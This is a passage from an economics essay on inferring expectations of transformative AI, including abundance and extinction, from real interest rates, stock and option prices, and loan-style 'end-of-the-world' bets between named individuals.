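The simple rule assumes that everybody knows how fast the economy will grow. If growth is uncertain, people save more in case things go badly, which lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth divided by σ². Suppose σ is 0.5 and news about AI raises expected growth by one percentage point, which adds two points to the real rate. If the news also raises the standard deviation of growth (its typical distance from the average) from 2 to 10 points, the added uncertainty subtracts about 1.9 points, and the rate barely moves (own calculation). Yields can therefore stay flat even when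 people's expectations change a lot.

### Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 blog post. They argued that because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

That November they expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It defines aligned transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. The paper gives no date for either, but it argues that real rates are a good tool for forecasting one, because the link between growth and real rates holds in most standard models of the economy, including those with borrowing limits or overlapping generations.

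Economists had disagreed about whether that link shows up in the data. According to Andrews and Farboodi, earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. One reason is that central banks raise rates to slow an overheated economy, so over a few years high rates tend to go with low growth. Chow and colleagues looked at horizons of ten years and longer, when that effect should have faded.

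They took real rates from the inflation-linked bonds of 14 countries. For a wider sample, they collected inflation and growth forecasts for 89 countries from a firm that surveys professional forecasters, and subtracted expected inflation from ordinary ten-year yields. They also tried to remove the part of each yield that pays investors for default risk.

When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point depending on the bonds and the period. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in how much real rates changed.

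The slope also comes from small changes. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, since those were mostly noise from volatile periods. If the same slope held for a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth, real rates would rise by about 15 percentage points (own calculation), but that jump is more than 50 times larger than any change in the sample. The November 2023 version of the paper describes a test, still in progress, that would use announcements of new patents to show whether growth expectations *cause* rates to rise.

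No such data can exist for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at people who learned that they would live longer or shorter than they had thought. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study from Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about their survival. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

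These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. The evidence on shared dangers is thinner. A comparison of 19 rich countries found that, in the 1980s, people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was more common. Chow and colleagues also cite American surveys from the Cold War, but they describe these as linking fear of war with *more* saving, which would count against the theory, though they may have misstated the result. A nuclear war would also leave survivors, who could use their savings if the banks still worked, so people who fear one still have a reason to save.

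By mid-2026 the argument had not changed much. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version of the paper and report that it again finds higher real rates where growth and expected growth are higher. That spring, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

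### What a yield can exclude

If everybody were certain that transformative AI was coming, the effect on yields would be obvious. Suppose the real rate is 2 percent now and everybody knows that 30 percent growth will start in 20 years, raising the rate to 31 percent from then on. A 30-year bond would yield about 11.7 percent, the average rate over its life (own calculation).

A mere chance has a much smaller effect. At 2 percent, a 30-year bond that pays a dollar costs about 55 cents. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dollar will be worthless when the bond pays, either because everybody is dead or because everybody has all they want. The bond is then worth a tenth less, or 49 cents, and its yield rises to 2.35 percent. The general formula for the increase is:

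added yield = ln(1 ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T

Here p is the chance that a dollar becomes worthless before the bond pays, T is the number of years until it pays, and ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 10 percent and T at 30, this gives 0.35 percentage points. The table shows other cases (own calculation).

| Chance that a dollar becomes worthless before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
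|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The effect is small because the bond keeps its full value if nothing happens, and that outcome accounts for most of its price. The loss also spreads over all the years until the bond pays.

These figures are an upper limit for abundance, because a boom that begins in the 29th year hardly changes what a dollar is worth in the 30th. If 30 percent growth is equally likely to start at any time in the 30 years, and relative risk aversion is 2, a 50 percent chance of such growth adds about 2.1 points instead of 2.3 (own calculation).

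Turning an actual yield into a probability requires knowing what the yield would be if nobody expected either outcome, and no market quotes that baseline. The next table uses a made-up real yield of 2.5 percent for both a 10-year and a 30-year bond and shows the chance of a worthless dollar that each baseline would imply (own calculation).

| Yield if nobody expected either outcome | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
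|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 36% |
| 0% | 22% | 53% |
| −1% | 30% | 65% |

A yield of 2.5 percent would therefore show that investors who behave as the rule assumes were not nearly certain of either outcome. It couldn't rule out a 10 percent chance within 30 years, or even a chance of one in three. Even a good estimate of the baseline could be off by one percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, compare four models that estimate the long-run real rate from bond prices, and the estimates typically differ by about a point. On a 30-year bond, a one-point difference corresponds to a 26 percent chance (own calculation).

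The shorter bond gives a sharper test. If investors had agreed with Metaculus's median date of October 2032 for general AI, and had thought it would quickly make money worthless, ten-year real yields would have been about seven percentage points above their baseline. The ten-year American real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, which would imply a baseline of about minus 5 percent, and that is hard to believe. So investors then didn't hold both beliefs, though they could have held either one. The argument is strongest against the view that an overwhelming change will come within a few years.

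The tables also assume that every version of transformative AI makes money worthless. But for the trader in an earlier example, whose forecast mixed extinction, lost wages and shared abundance, a dollar was worth 1.23 times as much with transformative AI as without it. If she thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before a 30-year bond pays, and the bond is sure to pay, she values the bond about 11 percent more than if she expected no transformative AI. A market of people like her would have a yield about 0.36 percentage points lower (own calculation), so a low yield would not be evidence against transformative AI.

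### Whether savers behave this way

Many people doubt that anybody saves less because of a coming catastrophe. Someone who fears the end of the world may still save as if she will survive, because her savings matter only if she does.

The Ramsey rule already allows for this. Suppose a woman divides a fixed sum between now and retirement, has a relative risk aversion of 1, and discounts the future only for the risk that the world ends. If she is sure to survive, she saves half. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the world ends before she retires, she saves a third (own calculation). She still plans for survival, but she saves less because an extra dollar later has only a 50 percent chance of being useful. Unlike the card player, who gives up nothing by playing for his lucky cards, she gives up dinners and holidays to save. The theory needs people to shift their spending somewhat,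 and the studies from Malawi suggest that at least some do.

A more serious doubt is whether bondholders have thought about AI at all. Most households don't consult forecasts of world output before paying into a pension. Chow and colleagues reply that this needn't matter, as long as investors in financial markets can foresee what households can't. A professional who expected yields to rise by several points could sell long-term bonds now and buy them back for less later.

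This works well if others come to share her view within a year or two. If they don't until the last moment, she has to hold the position for a long time, and by the time she is proved right she may be dead, or so rich that the gain matters little to her. Reselling a YES share on extinction has the same problem. A believer can also borrow and spend, but her bank will limit how much, and one person's mortgage doesn't move the market for government bonds. Yields could therefore stay low even if a well-informed minority were sure that transformative AI was near. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this when they say that either transformative AI is far off or markets are inefficient.

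People may also care about more than how much they consume. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a case where the kind of growth matters, in which new products keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. If AI made it possible to buy 20 more years of healthy life, a couple who expected to be five times richer might still want to save for it. An extra dollar also stays valuable if people care only about having more than their neighbors, since a boom that enriches everybody leaves them wanting money as much as before.

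In both cases, expected abundance would not affect real interest rates, but expected extinction would still raise them. Chow and colleagues reply that few people care only about how they compare with their neighbors, so some of the effect of abundance should remain. That seems right for a tenfold rise in living standards. Their reply about new products is weaker, because nobody knows what will be for sale.

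### Yields around the release of AI models

Andrews and Farboodi avoid the baseline problem by looking at changes in yields over a few weeks instead of their level. If investors take transformative AI seriously, yields should move when news about AI arrives. In the simple version of the theory, good news about AI progress should raise yields.

They collected the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks on either side. The windows overlap because 16 of the dates fall in 2025, so they used a regression that lets one day count toward several releases.

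Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Most of the drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts often get to try a model early, so some of the news may have leaked.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by which way the Metaculus date for general AI moved. That gave 17 "faster" releases, around which the date moved closer, and 13 "slower" ones. The drop in yields came almost entirely from the faster group.

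With so few dates, the pattern could be luck, so they ran three tests:

- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year, and counted how often the random dates produced a change as large as the real one.
- They kept the release dates fixed and slid the series of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, but it needs data from long after each release, so they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.
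- They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, and checked whether the two rankings agreed.

The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases were unrelated to yields. Andrews and Farboodi corrected these probabilities to account for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
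|---|---|---|
| All, random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All, shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| Faster, random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| Faster, shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| Slower, random dates | 98% | 74% |
| Slower, shifted yields | 100% | 100% |
| All, agreement of rankings | 0.3% | 44% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the short window and weak for the long one. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller of the two p-values gives a single p-value for both windows. For all releases together, that is about 8 percent with random dates and 16 percent with shifted yields. The evidence is stronger for the faster group, at about 1 and 6 percent.

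Other events could have moved yields on those dates. For example, GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios removed the statistical significance. The drop in yields for faster releases remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and the effect was in the same direction in 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately.

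They also checked whether the whole drop in yields could come from investors becoming less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of limitless abundance. If it did, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that pay on the same day would gain the same percentage, because a change in the chance of a worthless dollar affects both prices by the same proportion. Ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of nine years and longer, though the difference was only marginally significant at the shorter end of that range. So something else contributed to the drop, probably a fall in expected inflation. The test doesn't show whether the chance of a worthless dollar also changed.

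### How large the change in beliefs would have to be

Andrews and Farboodi used a model close to the Ramsey rule to infer changes in investors' beliefs from the drop in real rates more than ten years ahead. The average release lowered those rates by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If the cause was lower expected growth, and relative risk aversion is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If the cause was a lower perceived chance of extinction or limitless abundance, they cut its yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. Both changes could also have contributed. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to have had almost no effect, because it would have lowered distant rates more than nearer ones, and they found no such difference.

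Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points less growth a year, or 2.93 points off the yearly odds. Neither is easy to believe. For the second, investors would need to have put the odds at 2.93 percent or more in each of the distant years before ChatGPT came out, or about 26 percent over years 11 to 20 (own calculation). They would then have given up nearly all of that fear or hope while AI systems went from writing passable essays to passing professional exams.

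Andrews and Farboodi call these magnitudes surprisingly large and the assumptions implausible. Their earlier abstract, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, led the blog Marginal Revolution to answer "No" to the title's question of whether markets believe in transformative AI. In the July 2026 version, they conclude that investors may well take the possibility seriously, because their trades respond to news about it. A fall in yields fits the simple theory poorly, but it isn't a sign that investors are indifferent to transformative AI.

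Yields may have failed to rise after slower releases because even those releases made human-level AI seem more likely. The Metaculus forecast on human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points on average around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 around the faster ones. Investors who cared about that question would have seen both as good news, with the slower releases slightly less good. But the forecast had passed 95 percent by the fall of 2023 and hardly moved afterwards, so the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from the first year.

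### Other reasons why yields might fall on good news

The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes American government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth ran 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would raise revenue by much more than mandatory spending.

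They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, and lower ordinary yields by 0.7 points (about one point elsewhere in the article). They account for real interest rates rising with growth, as the Ramsey rule implies, and find that the debt's added safety has a larger effect on yields. In the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. An upward revision of about 0.013 points in yearly growth would explain that fall (own calculation), which is far more plausible than the revisions in the previous section.

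But the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, according to Andrews and Farboodi, though this reading suggests it should have fallen. Kung, Lustig and Paron also attribute more than a third of the effect to lower expected inflation, which can't explain why inflation-linked yields fell. They project a total budget deficit over the next 30 years, so investors must be counting on what happens after 2055. And Congress might return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

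*Wealth shifting to shareholders.* Maresca's earlier model, in which households race to own capital before AI arrives, predicts higher interest rates. His newer paper finds the opposite. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, and the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

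The earlier example of the translator and the shareholder shows how this can happen. Suppose her consumption falls by a third over ten years while his doubles. With ρ at 1 percent and relative risk aversion of 2, she would be willing to lend at a real rate as low as minus 7 percent, because she will badly need the money later. He would be willing to borrow at up to 15 percent. If they could lend to each other without limit, the rate would settle at about 9 percent, which is what the Ramsey rule gives for their total consumption (own calculation). But if he can't borrow much, or nobody will accept his future AI profits as security, her willingness to lend sets the rate. Good news about AI then lowers safe yields even though the economy as a whole is expected to boom.

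*A savings glut.* The economist Ricardo Caballero, whose 2026 paper Andrews and Farboodi describe, reaches a similar result without anybody getting poorer. Rich households save a larger share of what they have than others. If AI makes the owners of AI companies richer, they put some of the money into bonds, which lowers interest rates. Lower rates in turn support high share prices and more investment in AI. This is the most optimistic of the three readings because everybody's consumption can rise.

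All three explain why good news lowers yields, but none explains why bad news doesn't raise them.

### Open-weight models and the rise in rates since 2020

Building on Andrews and Farboodi's work, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed-weight models, which only their developer can run, and rose around the release of open-weight models, which anybody can download. All the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed-weight.

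One possible reason is that closed models concentrate the profits among a few shareholders, while open ones spread the gains more widely and give ordinary savers less to fear. That would fit Maresca's model or Caballero's better than an explanation based on the government budget, which would benefit from growth of either kind. This is only a guess, though, and there are few open releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around the faster ones, but less clearly.

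Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline, and many commentators credit AI. Christensen and Rudebusch tested this explanation by adding up the changes in their four estimates of the rate within a day of 26 AI releases between November 2022 and September 2025. Each estimate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points over those days. News about the federal budget accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

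Christensen and Rudebusch use windows of three days, while Andrews and Farboodi use windows of several weeks, so slow drift in yields can't be the only reason their results agree. The two studies do use nearly the same dates, though Christensen and Rudebusch corrected the date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. Their method would miss gradual changes in beliefs, and changes caused by something other than a release, such as a company's plans for data centers.

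Those plans could raise real rates even if nobody expects transformative AI. A firm that borrows billions of dollars for chips and power stations competes with other borrowers for savings. A Reuters columnist reported in 2026 that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, expect the AI boom to keep real rates higher than in the 2010s for similar reasons. Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction. Governor Michael Barr argued in 2026 that AI would raise the long-run rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, allowing lower rates.

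A one-percentage-point rise in 30-year real yields could therefore have at least two explanations. Investors might have come to see a 26 percent chance that money would be worthless within 30 years, or technology companies might want to build more data centers than savers were willing to fund at the old rate.

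## Reading expectations of transformative AI from stock and option prices

An inflation-linked bond pays the same real amount whether or not AI transforms the economy, so its price depends mostly on how much people will value money when the bond pays. A share's payout depends on the company's profits, which AI would also change. This makes it harder to infer beliefs about AI from share prices than from bond yields.

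### Larger profits, discounted more heavily

Suppose investors learn that in 20 years the economy will be ten times larger than they had expected, and that a broad stock fund will pay out ten times as much that year. Each dollar will matter less to them because they will be ten times richer than they had expected. How much less depends on σ, which measures how readily people shift spending between years. In the simplest models, a tenfold rise in consumption divides the value of a dollar by 10^(1/σ) (own calculation).

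| σ | Value of a dollar, compared with no boom | Value today of the fund's payout, compared with no boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One hundredth | One tenth |
| 1 | One tenth | The same |
| 2 | About one third | About three times as much |

News of faster growth therefore raises share prices if σ is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. Chow and colleagues give this as one of four reasons not to use stock prices to forecast AI. (One sentence in their 2023 draft reverses the direction, but their example has it right.) They note that macroeconomists usually set σ below 1 and that asset-pricing economists usually set it above 1. They also cite an estimate of 0.1, based on mortgage borrowers' behavior. With that value, even a doubling of the economy would cut the value of the fund's payout to about 1/500 (own calculation).

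Extinction makes shares as worthless as bonds, so the risk of it can offset the effect of an expected boom on share prices. Steady share prices therefore don't rule out that investors see a substantial chance of both. Suppose σ is 2, and investors see a 20 percent chance of the tenfold boom and a 43 percent chance that everybody dies before the payout. The fund then costs almost exactly what it would cost if they expected neither. Under the same beliefs, a 20-year bond would lose more than half its value, which would add about 4.2 percentage points to its yield (own calculation).

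### Who would earn the profits

A boom might also bypass publicly traded companies. Chow and colleagues point out that the winning developer might be privately held, might be nationalized by a government, or might have promised to give away profits above some limit.

Comparing companies with each other avoids part of this problem, because a change in the value of money affects all of them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argued that if AGI were near, the prices of companies that would benefit from it should rise relative to those of companies it would replace, and judged that asset prices looked normal. Most of the recent rise in AI stocks came later. But even a wide gap wouldn't be strong evidence that investors expect AGI, because they would also pay more for chip makers if they only expected these companies to have ten very good years.

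The comparison can work for a disaster with survivors. Chow and colleagues cite a study finding that, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles lost more of their value. Extinction would destroy every company, so the comparison could not detect it.

News about AI hasn't had a clear effect on share prices. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method for bond yields to the S&P 500 and to the chip maker Nvidia. Around both faster and slower model releases, prices mostly moved as they did around random dates. This doesn't show that investors learned nothing, because a release can raise both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and these effects can offset each other.

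*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) does find an effect, but from a risk very different from human extinction. It measures the amount of news about AI's threat to public information and about the policy response. This measure peaks mainly when governments act on AI. Shares that tend to rise when there is more of this news than expected have later earned higher returns. The paper interprets the extra return as compensation for bearing uncertainty about AI policy.

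Companies' investment may be a better guide to expected growth than their share prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, which forecasters expect roughly to double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain. This method would probably miss the risk of extinction, because managers have no reason to invest less if nobody would survive to hold them accountable for poor returns.

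Land and commodities have similar problems. If AI can replace workers but nothing can replace land, rents could soar. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and landowners' share of income doubles, so rents rise 20-fold. With σ at 0.5, those future rents would still be worth only a fifth as much today as without the boom (own calculation). Leases that run for up to 1,000 years offer a longer horizon than any bond. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow and colleagues report that the discount rates in such contracts are surprisingly low, certainly below 10 percent. They call this potentially very useful evidence but add caveats, including that nobody can bet against an overpriced lease by selling it short.

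### AI stocks as insurance against AI

The translator in the earlier example feared losing her job to AI. If AI companies would prosper in the same event, she could insure herself by buying their shares, and people like her would push up the price. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity. When it comes, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the share that goes to ordinary households falls by half, so they consume 25 percent less than before. The rest goes to people who own private AI companies, such as founders. Households can buy listed stocks but not stakes in these companies.

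In Chen's model, AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent after it. Because the economy also grows, their dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. Chen sets relative risk aversion at 4, so a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. AI stocks therefore pay their highest dividends when households most need the money.

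The table shows Chen's prices as multiples of yearly dividends. If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of stock would cost about 9.5 times their dividends (own calculation).

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
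| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of this event doubles the price of AI stocks relative to others. Extinction risk narrows the gap because the insurance AI stocks provide has no value to investors if they die.

In this model, investors pay more for AI stocks because they are afraid. If the singularity made everybody 50 percent richer, AI stocks would cost only about 9.1 times their dividends, slightly less than with no singularity at all. If people were much less cautious, with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the same benign singularity would instead raise the price of AI stocks, relative to dividends, to 1.6 times that of other stocks (own calculation). In Chen's full table, the same ratio appears when households face a 0.8 percent yearly risk of a singularity that impoverishes them and has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. An observer therefore can't tell from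 this ratio alone whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

Chen writes in the preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper from his outline, and that one of its propositions, about when households would want to block AI, is wrong as stated. The prices don't depend on that proposition, and recalculating the 1 percent rows gives the same figures (own calculation).

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Listed AI companies have to do well in the same event that hurts households. If private firms took the profits instead, listed shares would be poor insurance. If people could buy the private stakes, the premium would mostly vanish, so it should shrink as large AI developers list their shares. Expected redistribution would also lower the premium, because households that count on government transfers need less insurance. In a more extreme version, where the economy grows tenfold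 and households still lose half their consumption, the price of AI stocks becomes infinite, which suggests that the model breaks down there.

Chen offers little evidence that investors think this way. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but he concedes that part of this reflects growing earnings. The results on Nvidia don't support his case either, because if investors bought its shares as insurance, a release that brought mass unemployment closer should have raised the price.

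### Cowen's challenge

If prices can't show whether investors are hopeful or afraid about AI, the trades of people who say they are afraid might. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that anyone who expects AI to end in disaster should in some way bet against the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in stocks.

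A put option is the right to sell something at a set price until a set date. Suppose a stock fund trades at $100 and a one-year put at $60 costs $1. If the fund falls to $30, each put pays $30, so $5,000 of puts would pay $150,000. If the fund stays above $60, the holder loses the $5,000 and has to buy new puts for the following year.

Buying puts would be pointless if everybody died at once. But Cowen thinks that many, perhaps nearly all, of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm, long before the end, when the holder could cash in. She could then spend the money on her family or on preventing the worst. This is a good answer to the claim that doom can't be hedged, since money probably matters most in such intermediate outcomes. Some people say that markets misprice remote risks, but Cowen replies that if puts are too cheap, that is one more reason to buy them.

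Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how often the disaster would come with such a warning. Suppose ordinary crashes return, on average, 60 cents of every dollar she spends on puts. To break even, she needs crashes caused by AI to return the other 40 cents. If those crashes pay $30 per dollar spent, they must add about 1.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash. If she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent a year, at least 44 percent of those catastrophes would have to begin with a crash that leaves her time to collect. If she puts it at 1 percent, the puts lose money on average even if every catastrophe begins that way (own calculation, valuing a dollar equally in all outcomes). In some slow disasters the market might not crash, because companies could keep earning record profits while people lost control of the AI systems that ran them.

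Selling short is riskier than buying puts. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so she loses when prices rise. If she has $100,000 and sells $100,000 of stock short, she loses everything if prices double. Prices double in about seven years if they rise 10 percent a year, and in under three years at 30 percent (own calculation, ignoring interest and dividends). The blog Strange Loop Canon warns that she might be wiped out while waiting for others to agree with her. A short seller who expects an AI boom before the disaster should expect this to happen to her.

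The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, gives the most direct reply. He thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which makes shorting a terrible idea, and sees a real but smaller chance that it kills everyone, which makes shorting pointless. The columnist Matthew Yglesias takes the same side in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia. Some of them recommend call options on index funds, which pay if the market soars. He argues that, in market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble, and admits it is a little embarrassing that their position isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

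Cowen dismisses such purchases as "easy bets", because stocks can earn a normal return even for somebody whose theory is wrong. He has a point, since owning Nvidia doesn't show whether the owner fears extinction. But someone who expects extinction without a crash beforehand has little reason to own puts, so not owning them is weak evidence that she doesn't fear it.

Selling long-term government bonds short, the trade described in the last section, fits Chivers's beliefs better, since either of his outcomes should raise yields. Chow and colleagues estimate that a rise of three percentage points in yields would cut the value of a fund of such bonds by 60 percent. Their rule of thumb overstates the effect of large changes, and the loss would be nearer 45 percent (own calculation). But yields have fallen around AI releases, the kind of news the trade was meant to profit from, so it would have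 lost money on those dates. It also fails if humanity dies before other investors change their minds. Chow and colleagues answer that this objection requires believing both that the takeover would be extremely sudden and that professional investors would not see it coming.

Strange Loop Canon applies the same argument to people who campaign about AI risk. Anyone who refuses to bet because the market will never catch on must also think they can't persuade many others in time, which is an awkward position for someone writing books to persuade them. Strange Loop Canon concedes, though, that no market bet is available to someone who expects sudden doom with no warning.

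The start of the Covid pandemic illustrates Cowen's point. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post recalls that in late January 2020 people in their circle still thought the virus would probably be contained, but by mid-February everyone they knew was bracing for it to reach the United States. American stocks began to crash on 20 February, and according to another commenter, some people who had bought puts made large profits. The commenters disagree about whether the market was slow or was sensibly waiting for proof that the virus was spreading outside China. These buyers had to wait only a few weeks, whereas someone who has bought puts since 2015 out of fear of AI would have paid for 11 years of them by now.

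### What option prices can rule out

Put and call prices also limit the probabilities that traders as a whole can assign to large market moves. Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and a call option that pays $1 for each point the index is above 200 in two years costs 20 cents. The option would pay $100 if a boom took the index to 300, so the risk-neutral probability of such a boom is at most 0.2 percent. If the boom doubled traders' consumption and their relative risk aversion were 2, the highest probability they could assign to it would be about 0.8 percent. If it multiplied their consumption by ten, the limit would be about 17 percent.

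The limit on the probability traders can assign is tighter for a crash. If a put that pays the amount by which the index falls below 50 costs 40 cents, a fall to 10 has a risk-neutral probability of at most 1 percent. If such a crash halved traders' consumption, the probability they actually assign to it could be at most about 0.25 percent (own calculations, ignoring interest). There is no limit for extinction, because a put that nobody is alive to cash is worth nothing, however likely extinction is.

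## Writing an extinction bet as a loan

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so in a loan bet the optimist "prepays the pessimist," as Caplan (2026) puts it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The optimist, who expects humanity to survive, hands over money now, and the pessimist, who expects extinction, repays it with a premium if people are still around on an agreed date. If the pessimist is right, she has had extra money to spend and never has to pay it back.

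### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks that superintelligent machines will probably kill everyone, proposed a version in 2007. In his example, one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The person who expects 2030 pays the other an ounce of gold a year until 2020, then gets back two ounces a year until 2030. Getting two ounces back for each one after ten years is a return of about 7.2 percent a year in gold (own calculation). Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected an apocalypse.

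The economist Robin Hanson replied that the market would only show interest rates. The price of future money in today's money reflects both people's impatience and their doubts about being repaid, and the two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added a note to his proposal saying it wouldn't work.

The economist Garett Jones described the same structure in Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested that someone who takes $1 today should promise $2 in 12 years if she can offer collateral (property that the lender may take if she doesn't pay), and perhaps $4 if she can't. These are yearly rates of about 5.9 and 12.2 percent before inflation. A lender who would accept a safe $2 would want $4 if he saw only a 50 percent chance of being repaid (own calculation). Jones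 thought the pessimist's real difficulty would be her trustworthiness. Several of his readers said ordinary long-term debt already serves the same purpose.

### The bets people have made

Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known loan bet in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, they will agree on another or ask a third party. Under the terms, which Econlib published and Caplan repeats in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

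Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world, though he could not collect. He notes that, for this reason, he would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal charities to work on AI risk, made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn is an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, published on 4 June 2024, Grilo (2024) reports that he sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, multiplied by the rise in American consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027. The payment is due in January 2028 and will go to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

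Colbourn then took Caplan's bet as well. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan doesn't give a date of signature, but Caplan's blog *Bet On It* (2026) carries the announcement under 21 April 2026, when he had already paid. (He spells the name Colburn.)

In an older bet, made in 2012, a reader of an internet forum paid Yudkowsky $100 in return for a promise of $200, adjusted for purchasing power, if the world as we know it still exists 100 years later.

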